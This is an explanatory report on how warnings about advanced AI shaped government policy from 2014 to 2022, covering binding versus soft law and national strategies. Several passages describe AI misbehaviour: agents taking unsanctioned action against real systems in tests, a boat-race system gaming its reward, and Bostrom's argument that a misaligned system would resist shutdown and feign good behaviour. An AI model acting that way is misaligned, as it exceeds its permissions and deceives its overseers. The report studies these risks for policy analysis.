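# How warnings about advanced AI became government policy

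## What separates a warning, a principle and a binding rule

AI governance is the set of laws, agreements, standards and promises through which governments, international bodies and companies guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Part of it responds to warnings that advanced AI could do severe harm or escape human control. Researchers have made these warnings since 2014, and the heads of AI companies later joined them. Governments have responded with declarations, strategies, codes, testing institutes and some laws.

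Most of that output is not legally binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including the European Union. Only 22 percent of the provisions it identifies are in binding law. It therefore helps to ask both whether a warning contributed to an AI policy and whether anyone has to obey that policy. Answering these questions requires defining a few terms.

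### Ethics, safety and four technical terms

AI ethics covers fairness, privacy, transparency, accountability and rights in the use of AI. If a benefits office's staff used to reject applicants from one district more often than applicants from others, a model trained on those decisions will probably repeat the pattern, and people will lose money the state owes them. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk for any model that learns from historical administrative records. The remedies it lists, which are familiar from public law, are review by an official who can override the output, an explanation, and a way to appeal.

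AI safety is work and policy meant to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control, above all with advanced systems. In July 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests of their abilities. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues, and two leading developers published similar accounts.

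One law can address both civil rights and safety. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores AI policies on five aims. It scores "civil & human rights" separately from "safety & security" because a single bill may pursue either or both, to different degrees. People focused on one concern have sometimes disagreed with those focused on the other, and some critics hold that talk of catastrophe draws lawmakers' attention away from harms already happening.

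Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they train the system on a measurable stand-in, which it can satisfy without doing what they intended. In one well-known case, designers rewarded a system for hitting targets along the track of a simulated boat race. It scored best by circling and hitting the same few targets instead of finishing the race.

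Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Schwab and colleagues include in this category systems that resist or get around human oversight, and systems that recursively self-improve by doing the research that produces their more capable successors.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. "General-purpose" describes the range of tasks a model can do, and "frontier" describes its standing among its contemporaries, so a frontier model can lose the label without changing at all. That is awkward for anyone drafting a law. One answer is a compute threshold: an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which a rule applies. The European Union presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a Californian statute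 of 2025, Senate Bill 53, sets its line for frontier models at 10<sup>26</sup>, ten times higher. (How developers do the count is a matter for the account of the European law.)

A compute threshold doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, but it lets a developer know in advance whether the model will fall above or below it. Most governments have not taken this approach. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, seventeen define general-purpose AI or something close to it, and fifteen of those rely on a verbal description or on the kind of content a model produces.

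### The ladder of instruments

The texts that governments and companies issue about AI run from plain speech to outright control over what may go on sale.

| Instrument | What it is | Example | If someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A claim that harm may come | Statement on AI Risk, 2023 | Nothing |
| Declaration | Governments jointly record a concern or aim | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Diplomatic embarrassment |
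| Principle | A stated value with no specific duty, checker or penalty | OECD AI Principles, 2019 | Criticism |
| Strategy | A government's plan for its own agencies and money | US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Political criticism |
| Voluntary commitment | A public promise of specific conduct that no law enforces | Company pledges at the Seoul summit, 2024 | Damage to reputation |
| Technical standard or code | Detailed instructions for meeting an aim or a legal duty | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, 2025 | A signatory loses one way of showing that it complies with the law |
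| Statute with penalties | A legal duty with a sanction behind it | EU AI Act, 2024 | Fines |
| Approval before release | A regulator must agree before a product reaches the market | New medicines | The product stays off the market |

A warning is the least binding of the three, but it can use very strong language. The Statement on AI Risk, signed by leading scientists and company heads, says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", but it does not ask any named person to do anything.

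The example on the top rung is a medicine because AI examples are scarce. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign, wants independent experts to evaluate dangerous models before deployment. Schwab and colleagues found no instrument that requires this in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test new models before release, but by arrangement with the developers, and testers report getting days rather than weeks for the work.

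The order of the rungs is rough. Prabhakar and colleagues use a five-step scale that begins with strategies and white papers and ends with broad statutes backed by strong penalties. In the middle they put rules that apply only to firms selling to the government, a form the table leaves out. They also caution against treating the forms as interchangeable. A legislature can create a duty and leave later rules to set out how it works, and a voluntary guide can describe good practice in more detail than any statute yet carry no penalty.

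The content of a text does not determine whether it is binding. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a standard work on international agreements, points out that a declaration its signatories call non-binding could have exactly the same content as a treaty. It grades agreements on three scales. Obligation is whether the parties are legally bound, precision is how exactly the text defines the conduct, and delegation is how much power a third party has to interpret and apply it. An agreement can be high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, for example, is binding and quite precise but gives almost no authority to any outside body.

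Governments sometimes stop at a warning or a principle to avoid acting. But Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that states and firms often prefer softer arrangements for the advantages those arrangements offer. Abbott and colleagues note that they suit fields where norms are contested and states guard their sovereignty. Governments can also add stricter rules later. In 1985 they concluded a convention on the ozone layer that was binding but consisted mostly of general exhortation, and two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set precise and detailed rules.

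### Four questions that test whether a text binds

You can classify almost any text as a warning, a principle or a binding rule by asking whom it binds, what exactly they must do or avoid, who checks, and what happens after a breach.

Political scientists distinguish rules from norms and shared habits. In *A Grammar of Institutions*, Crawford and Ostrom broke the sentences that govern behaviour into parts, which *People Don’t Talk in Institutional Statements* (Watkins and Westphal, 2015) illustrates with an example from village life. Villagers must not let their animals trample the irrigation channels, or else the owner pays a fine. This rule has an actor, a "must not", an act, a condition and an "or else". Without the fine it would be a norm, and without the "must not" as well, only a shared habit. In Ostrom's account, there must also be another rule backing the fine and someone whose job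 is to watch for offenders.

AI rules often leave these questions unanswered. Schwab and colleagues recorded 127 prohibitions, and 56 percent don't specify who would detect a breach. More than half of the rest leave the regulated party to monitor itself. Of 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, 19 state no consequence for failing to report. The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Without a stated period, there is no point at which a developer has clearly broken this rule. European data-protection law, by contrast, sets a deadline of 72 hours.

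The invented sentence "AI should be safe" fails all four questions. Here is how a drafter might repair it.

1. *Name who must act.* "Companies that train AI models should make them safe." This catches a two-person start-up along with the largest laboratory, so the drafter adds a threshold: "Any company that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations should make it safe."
2. *Turn "should" into "must".* The sentence sounds sterner and hardly changes, because nobody can tell what would count as a breach. Of the 94 provisions that Schwab and colleagues coded as "must" requirements, most sit outside binding law.
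3. *Replace "safe" with an act and a date.* "The company must test whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and whether it obeys a shutdown command, at least thirty days before release."
4. *Appoint a checker.* "The company must send the results to the national AI regulator, which may repeat the tests."
5. *Add the "or else".* "A company that releases a model without doing so must pay a fine of up to 3 percent of its yearly sales."

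The sentence is now an enforceable rule, but it is narrower than the slogan. It doesn't cover fraud, biased decisions or any model below the threshold. Worse, a company could run both tests, submit alarming results on time and still lawfully release the model. One more sentence would close that gap and move the text to the top rung: "No company may release such a model until the regulator has approved it in writing."

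Each repair has a drawback. Writing two particular tests into a statute assumes they will still be the right tests in three years, and Carvão and colleagues report the worry that prescriptive rules for a new technology freeze early assumptions into law. They cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments can steer a technology early on but do not yet know its effects, and by the time they do, changing course is difficult. Legislators can partly avoid this by writing a vague law and giving another body the power to settle the details. A vague law backed by a strong court can bind more tightly than a detailed one that nobody enforces. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, is imprecise, but Abbott and colleagues still class it as hard law because courts have authority to interpret and apply it.

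People often follow norms and guidance that don't legally bind them. Watkins and Westphal drew on 80 interviews with people who restore woodland around Chicago, and found that both norms and formal rules guided behaviour there. Japan has no binding law of its own on general-purpose AI in the Schwab and colleagues dataset, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that firms take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey" because the government can use its purchasing to pressure them. Financial regulators get a similar effect from guidance to firms they already supervise. The four questions test legal force, so whether anyone complies needs separate evidence.

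### How to tell whether a warning caused a policy

Tracing a law passed in November to a warning made in May requires documentary evidence that the warning shaped the policy, because the order of events alone doesn't show influence.

Borrowed wording is the easiest evidence of influence to check. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wrote a definition of an AI system for its non-binding principles, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act uses the same one. This shows that the drafters drew on the OECD's text, but not why they wanted a law. It also matters where the borrowed words appear. When deciding which provisions to count, Schwab and colleagues separated those that act on a risk specific to general-purpose AI from those that only cite new AI developments as context. The same test works for warnings. If a preamble mentions human extinction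 but the articles below it only require labels on chatbots, the preamble is weak evidence that fear of extinction produced the articles.

Recorded meetings prove access, but ministers meet many people. A meeting is stronger evidence when the minutes show what the visitor asked for and the later text contains it. Appointments can be stronger still, when a government hires someone who gave the warning and lets that person draft or run the policy. The reasons officials give are the most direct evidence but also the easiest to misrepresent, because a minister announcing a new institute will choose the reason that sounds best at the time. Internal memos and sworn testimony deserve more trust than a press release.

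Each of these must be weighed against other explanations. A government may want to protect its own industry or win trade. It may also fear a rival. Carvão and colleagues observe that politicians in the United States frame AI as a winner-takes-all race for economic and geopolitical supremacy. Voters may be anxious, and vivid risks tend to draw attention away from dull ones. Or companies may want the rule. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation often serves the firms it regulates, because they have more at stake than scattered consumers and so lobby harder.

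Stigler's argument is especially awkward here because some of the people giving the warnings run AI companies. A chief executive can sincerely fear the technology and also profit from a rule that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Those motives are hard for outsiders to separate, but they can look for parts of a policy that the warning does not explain. If a government says it fears accidents but restricts only what foreigners may buy, rivalry is probably the better explanation, or at least a large part of it.

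### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the most widely used account of why governments act when they do, in a 1984 book on policymaking in Washington. As *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) summarises it, Kingdon saw three streams running more or less independently, rather than an orderly sequence in which officials spot a problem, study the options and choose the best. In the problem stream, attention shifts abruptly from one problem to the next, often after a dramatic event. In the policy stream, researchers, officials and lobbyists slowly revise proposals until they look workable, affordable and acceptable. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and the public mood.

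Major change becomes possible when, at the same time, people recognise a problem, a proposal is ready, and politicians have both motive and opportunity to adopt it. Kingdon called this a window of opportunity. These windows are usually short, and most close before anyone uses them. Attention shifts faster than people can draft a proposal, so one normally has to exist already. Its backers, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, wait for a problem to which they can attach their favourite solution.

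In this framework, a warning mainly affects the problem stream. It can make ministers pay attention, but it doesn't produce a bill or a majority to pass it. *Travelling Far and Wide?*, a study that applies the framework to autocracies, points out that a country can have all three streams in place and still do nothing.

DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that apply Kingdon's framework, and they concede a long-standing complaint that researchers use his terms without agreeing on what they mean. Researchers can also too easily look back at any new law and conclude that a policy window must have opened.

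Still, Kingdon's account gives good reasons not to infer from timing alone that a warning caused a law. A law passed six months after a warning may rest on a draft written years earlier to address another problem. A single event, such as the release of a startling new model, may have prompted both the warning and the law. Warnings about AI have also been so frequent since 2014 that almost any AI policy follows soon after one, while accounts of that policy leave out the warnings that led to no policy.

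The same policy can have different causes in different countries. Zahariadis compared privatisation in Britain, France and Germany. The British government did not want to invest in nationalised industries, the French put more weight on competition, and in Germany reunification created the opportunity. Someone with only the dates and statutes would have treated these as a single trend and looked for a common cause.

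## 2014 to 2019: the first warnings and the first ethical principles

Between 2014 and 2017, a fairly small group of philosophers, physicists and computer scientists got the press, and then some officials, interested in the idea that AI might escape human control. Governments listened, but they wrote mostly about other issues, such as biased decisions, privacy and jobs. Nearly everything they had produced on AI by the end of 2019 was a set of principles or a strategy.

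### What Bostrom, Hawking and the open letter warned of

The most detailed warning was *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually every field. Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could have almost any goal, even one as trivial as making paperclips. Whatever its goal, the system would be better able to achieve it by staying switched on, keeping the goal unchanged and gathering resources, and people might be an obstacle. If it could also improve its own design, it might become more capable than its makers before they could correct it. Testing might not reveal the danger, because a system with the wrong goal would have reason to behave well while people could still turn it off.

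In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, links his remark and Bostrom's book to the rapid progress of deep learning after 2012.

In early January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit, gathered researchers in Puerto Rico and issued an open letter. By 11 January, more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and all three founders of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought the year before. Hawking and Elon Musk also signed, and within days Musk gave $10 million for research grants,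 according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015).

The letter was much milder than Hawking had been. Its signatories wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and asked for research into how to achieve that, in economics and law as well as computer science. They didn't ask for legislation, so a government could give them most of what they wanted by funding research grants, and the United States did so in part.

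### The Asilomar principles and California's resolution

In January 2017 the institute held a second meeting, at Asilomar in California, where the participants agreed on 23 principles. Five concern research. Thirteen fall under "ethics and values" and cover matters such as privacy, human control and shared prosperity. The last five, on "longer-term issues", repeat the warnings of 2014 in nearly as strong terms. They call for planning and mitigation of risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact, and for "strict safety and control measures" on systems designed to improve or copy themselves.

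That last sentence uses the word "must", but it doesn't specify who has to apply the measures or who would check that they did, and it sets no penalty.

The following year California's legislators endorsed the whole list. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reproduces every principle word for word, which makes it a clear link between warning and official text. The Senate vote was unanimous, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). But a concurrent resolution only records the opinion of the two chambers. In this one the Legislature "expresses its support" for the principles as "guiding values", and the only action it requires is that the Chief Clerk of the Assembly send copies to the resolution's author.

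Five years later the Assembly adopted a nearly identical text, the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023), by 74 votes to 0. Votes like these are easy to win because the resolutions require nothing of anyone. The last step listed for *ACR 96* is a referral to a Senate committee.

### The White House report of 2016

The Obama administration had taken up the subject before Asilomar. In 2016 the White House science office co-hosted five public workshops, one of them on safety and control, and asked the public for comments, of which it received 161. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian safety group, compiled extracts in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

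Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed four research topics, including how to keep a system from resisting interruption and how to infer what its users value. Other respondents did not want officials to take up these concerns. Tim Day of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote that "hypothetical fears of rogue AI" rested on a misunderstanding of what AI is. Stephen Smith, responding for the main scientific association in the field, the AAAI, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it. But he also wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering, and he suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could keep up.

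The sceptics largely won. In the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), officials concluded that distant worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". One reason was time. They agreed with what they called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away, and they recalled that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, which in fact took forty years. (The forecasts were less settled than this suggests. The same report cites a survey in which half the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least even odds of arriving by 2040.)

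Their other reason was that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified: deal with today's security, privacy and safety problems, fund research on longer-term capabilities, and monitor developments. This argument is persuasive for research and monitoring, but less so for rules that are useful only if the fears are right, such as a duty to test a model for signs that it evades human control. A government that believes the danger is decades away has little reason to impose such a rule.

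The warnings still influenced a less prominent document, NITRD's companion research plan, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. A short passage on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment" calls for research on confining systems during evaluation, on inferring users' goals, and on checking that software which rewrites itself still behaves as its designers intended. The plan also quotes the research agenda behind the 2015 open letter and cites the letter in a footnote. The quotation appears, however, in the chapter on law and ethics, where it supports the point that engineers must decide what good behaviour means in each application.

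Barack Obama told *Wired* that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk" about superintelligence, and that it would be prudent to have benchmarks for detecting when general intelligence was approaching. The people giving the warnings had access to the top of government, and their concerns received a paragraph in a research plan. MIRI called the result "very promising", although it required nothing of companies.

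### The House of Lords committee of 2018

British legislators came to a similar view in October 2016, when a House of Commons committee worried about bias in AI systems and wanted further study before any regulation, as Ritchie and colleagues recount. The House of Lords appointed its own committee in June 2017. Its members visited DeepMind and Cambridge, so they also could have heard the warnings.

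In *AI in the UK* (2018), the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wrote that it had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real opportunities and risks to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". The risks it meant were old prejudices built into automated systems, a few companies holding most of the data, and lost jobs. The committee took warnings about deliberate misuse more seriously. It cited a February 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which Bostrom's institute had co-written, and recommended that research funders require applicants to show that they understood how others might misuse their work.

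The day after publication, The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) objected to the word "mundane" and cited Hawking, who had died a month earlier. Eight years later, the same chamber held a debate devoted to the subject, recorded in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

The committee judged AI-specific regulation "not appropriate at this stage". It proposed five ethical principles and a voluntary scheme for telling consumers when AI makes significant decisions about them. It also proposed a global summit, which it hoped would take place in London by the end of 2019. Britain hosted a summit in 2023, but on a different subject.

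Two governments heard warnings about loss of control but focused on bias and privacy, partly because officials relied on experts who doubted the warnings. Bias and privacy were also easier to act on, as Kingdon's account of policymaking would predict. Anyone worried about a biased lending system could point to people it had already harmed and to remedies in discrimination and data-protection law. The safety researchers had a hypothetical harm and a list of open technical problems. Ministers could fund work on those problems, but there was little to legislate.

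### The OECD and the G20

In May 2019, the OECD's 36 members and six other countries agreed to the most widely adopted AI principles of the period. Under these principles, AI should benefit people and the planet; it should respect human rights, democratic values and fairness; people should be able to understand and challenge its results; it should be robust, secure and safe; and those who build or run it should be accountable for whether it works properly. The OECD also made five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding, skills and international cooperation.

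A month later the leaders of the G20 welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's, extending the agreement to China, Russia, India and other countries outside the organisation. They called these principles non-binding. The G20 supported the five principles in the OECD text but merely took note of its recommendations for governments.

"Safe" here meant that a system should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. The OECD did not add until a 2024 revision that people should be able to override or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways. The 2019 text is low on all three of Abbott and colleagues' scales: obligation, precision and delegation. Officials used it nonetheless. Britain helped to draft the principles, and Ritchie and colleagues note that British government guidance on automated decisions still drew on them in 2023.

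### The EU expert group's guidelines

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. Smuha (2019) explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the group's tasks were to write ethics guidelines and to recommend policy and investment. Its 52 members published a draft of the guidelines that December, took comments, and released the final text on 8 April 2019. The guidelines set seven requirements for what the group called trustworthy AI.

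| Requirement | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions about a system and intervene in it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accurate and repeatable results |
| Privacy and data governance | Protection of personal data, and control over its quality and who sees it |
| Transparency | Records of how a system reached a decision, an explanation, and notice that one is dealing with a machine |
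| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, and access for people with disabilities |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Effects on the environment, social relations and democracy |
| Accountability | Audits, and redress for people whom a system harms |

The group went further than most by adding a list of questions that companies could use to assess their own systems. *No red lines*, an otherwise critical article by Klöver and Fanta, described the guidelines as remarkably concrete compared with earlier codes that stopped at buzzwords. But the guidelines were not legally binding. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation with a member in the group, supported their aims in *Laying down the law on AI* but insisted that a voluntary framework could only be a first step.

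### Metzinger's red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz and a member of the group, thought the process had gone wrong. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the retailer Zalando, had the job of drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand or control. By Metzinger's account, the group's chairman, a former Nokia executive, gently asked whether they could drop the phrase "non-negotiable". Then many industry representatives, along with members who wanted a "positive vision", insisted on removing "red lines" as well. The final text has "critical concerns" instead.

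Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company employees among the group's 52 members, or 26 people from industry including lobbying associations, against four experts in ethics. Metzinger described the outcome as "ethics washing", meaning that companies conduct an ethical debate to postpone or prevent legal regulation, and that politicians sometimes go along with this. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject. Haggstrom, who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out, shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

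Metzinger's statements angered other members. Quintarelli (2019), an Italian member, called many of them plainly false and offensive on an internet policy mailing list. He stressed that the members were independent and pointed out that they had added a paragraph on autonomous weapons even though defence was outside their mandate. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), the industry association's director, herself a member of the group, publicly praised the group's diversity and called its work a "breakthrough".

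A member who signed with an initial gave the fullest reply in an October 2022 message to the same mailing list. He remembered Metzinger's red lines as concerning superintelligence and conscious machines. He wrote that the group had two pages on these topics, which nearly everyone found about as credible as chemtrails. In his view, including the pages would have lent the topics credibility, but cutting them would have left the group open to accusations of ignoring humanity's future. They settled on a footnote. He said he had spent a Saturday morning getting agreement to change its description of these ideas from "science fiction" to "unrealistic". He also complained that Metzinger had unexpectedly gone to the press.

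That last complaint is doubtful, since three weeks before publication Metzinger (2019) had shown slides at the European Parliament stating that no non-negotiable red lines remained. On the rest, the two sides seem to be describing different cuts. The section on long-term risks was cut because other experts found the risks far-fetched, and Klöver and Fanta report that two of the group's philosophers of technology, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed. That disagreement among academics, much like the one in the White House submissions, doesn't explain why a ban on citizen scoring became a "concern". Metzinger's account of industry pressure remains the more plausible explanation for that change, although all of these accounts rely on the recollections of people with reputations to protect.

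### Evidence on whether principles work

By 2019, many organizations had published ethical principles for AI. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, reviewed 84 documents, most of them from 2016 or later, and coded the values in each. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. No value appeared in all 84. The counts also overstate the agreement, because the documents differed on what each value meant, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice.

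One experiment offers some direct evidence on whether reading such a text changes what people do. In *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave eleven short written dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the ACM, the main American computing society, and gave a control group no such instruction. They found no detectable difference between the two groups' answers. With 168 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and answers to invented dilemmas are only a rough guide to conduct at work. The code also covered computing in general, and nothing in the experiment enforced it. Still, a text that relies on being read should have close to its best chance of working when people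 are explicitly told to consider it.

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, offered an explanation in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Many AI principles resemble the four long used in medical ethics, which do seem to help in medicine. But doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a duty that overrides their employer's interests. They also have a long professional tradition and tested ways of turning principles into decisions, and courts and licensing boards can end their careers. AI developers have little of this. They work for firms that answer to shareholders, and they may never meet the people their systems affect. Mittelstadt argued that copying medicine's principles without its institutions leaves out what made them work. His argument is strong, and it implies that the same principles might work better if a regulator enforced them.

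Some critics concluded that the ethics should be abandoned. In *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, Van Maanen (2022) notes the opposite worry, that complaints about ethics washing can turn into a dismissal of ethics itself.

The better defence of ethical principles is that they can serve as a basis for later law. In 2018 the Lords committee wrote that a shared ethical framework would provide clarity immediately and "could underpin regulation" later, if Britain needed it. Something like this happened in Europe. The AI Act borrows the OECD's definition of an AI system, turns much of the seven requirements into legal duties for high-risk systems, and prohibits some forms of the social scoring that Metzinger had wanted to rule out.

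Klöver and Fanta report that the expert group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish the ethics guidelines on time, the kind of delay Metzinger complained of. The member who defended the group in 2022 conceded that politicians had adopted only a small part of its recommendations. When the Commission published its first plans for a law in February 2020, two of the group's ethicists objected in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. Any companies that hoped a debate about ethics would keep binding rules out of Europe were disappointed, though they may have gained some months. The group had given the drafters of the law little more than a footnote on loss of control.

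## 2020 to 2022: national strategies begin to mention alignment

In 2021, official documents began to mention safety researchers' concerns in the main text rather than in footnotes. A US commission, the British government and the UN Secretary-General each included a sentence or two on misaligned AI or catastrophic risk in documents mostly about growth, rivalry with China or international cooperation. That year, the European Commission also proposed its AI Act, and a Chinese government committee issued ethical norms for AI.

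### The US commission's report

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a 2018 defence law. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. In May 2020 the commission asked for written comments, and three safety groups sent a joint reply that September: the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

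*Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) mostly addressed risks that a defence official would already recognise, such as pandemics, drone swarms and wars that start by accident because automated systems react too fast. It recommended that the National Security Council appoint staff to coordinate AI policy, that the Pentagon include safety standards in its purchasing, and that the government spend more on safety research. It listed misalignment as one of several reasons why AI in a power grid or a nuclear command system might fail. It mentioned general AI in only one sentence, which said that its possible arrival "in coming years or decades" deserved particular attention in official forecasts, given its "tremendous risk and uncertainty".

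In a draft of January 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) described breakthroughs in general AI as "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but still recommended that the United States work towards them. The draft's passage on general AI didn't mention alignment, but the final version of the chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, warned that leaps in capability might call for new policies and technical advances to "assure that systems are aligned with goals and values".

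The commissioners therefore seem to have added this language in the last two months, but the change doesn't show who asked for it. NSCAI's *Final Report* lists among its commissioners Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had organised a study of AI's long-term risks in 2008 and 2009 and signed the 2015 open letter, and Jason Matheny, who had once worked at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford. People who took the concern seriously thus helped write the report, which is stronger evidence of influence than a letter from outside. The wording is still loose enough for almost any official to agree to, because the commissioners counted robustness and trustworthiness as parts of alignment.

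NSCAI divided the 16 chapters of its report between defending the country and "winning the technology competition". One chapter, on "justified confidence" in AI systems, covers testing, robustness and accountability. The commissioners warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They wanted $40 billion for AI research, which they called a "modest down payment", as VentureBeat reported in *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

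Governments acted mainly on the competitive part. According to the preface of NSCAI's *Final Report*, Congress had put some of the commission's earlier recommendations into a defence act before the report came out. In 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research, and that October the Commerce Department restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China. The export rules are binding and carry heavy penalties. They fit the commission's advice but can't be attributed to it alone, because the first Trump administration had been tightening controls on Huawei and other Chinese firms since 2018, as Ritchie and colleagues recount. The alignment sentence produced no comparable duty for American developers.

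### Britain's sentence on "non-aligned" AI

Boris Johnson raised the subject before his officials did, in a 2019 speech to the UN General Assembly. He asked whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". Ritchie and colleagues note that no policy immediately followed.

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, states that the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. This was probably the plainest acknowledgement of the problem by any national government up to then. It appears near the end of a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower" with the most "pro-innovation" regulation in the world.

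The strategy's section on long-term risk made a few commitments. The Office for AI, a small policy unit, would coordinate government work to assess long-term risks and would look at whether officials had enough technical expertise. Within a year, the government would set up teams to watch for developments relevant to AI safety. Later, it would work with defence and security officials and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. These were all commitments to find things out, and the section had no budget of its own. It also required nothing of companies, even though DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, was based in London.

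The link to the warnings is better documented here than in the American case. The strategy's notes cite Russell's book *Human Compatible* and a 2016 magazine article he wrote with the political scientist Allan Dafoe, "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". Three months before the strategy came out, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Future Proof*, a report on extreme risks co-written by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. *Future Proof* recommended that the government track AI progress more closely and bring in more technical experts. Ministers made similar promises in the strategy, though that doesn't prove they took the idea from the report. The government gave only one group of advisers a "central role" in gathering evidence: the AI Council, a panel from industry, universities and the public sector. The council's main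 request had been that Britain have an AI strategy at all.

In July 2022 the government published its plan for regulating AI, which included little about long-term risk. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, would apply common principles within their own sectors. In the policy paper, which Ritchie and colleagues quote, the government told regulators to focus on serious risks rather than "hypothetical or low risks", and to prefer guidance and voluntary measures to new burdens. Ministers wanted to regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself".

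The two positions are partly compatible. A medicines regulator can do its job without considering superintelligence, and a separate team could study the long-term risks. But regulating AI only by use leaves out training, where the safety researchers saw the danger. If a general-purpose model learns the wrong goal, it does so in training, before anyone has decided whether to use it in a bank or a hospital, and no sector regulator is responsible at that point. The government left room to fill this gap by saying it would consider whether the system needed new institutions to anticipate future challenges, but in 2022 the gap remained.

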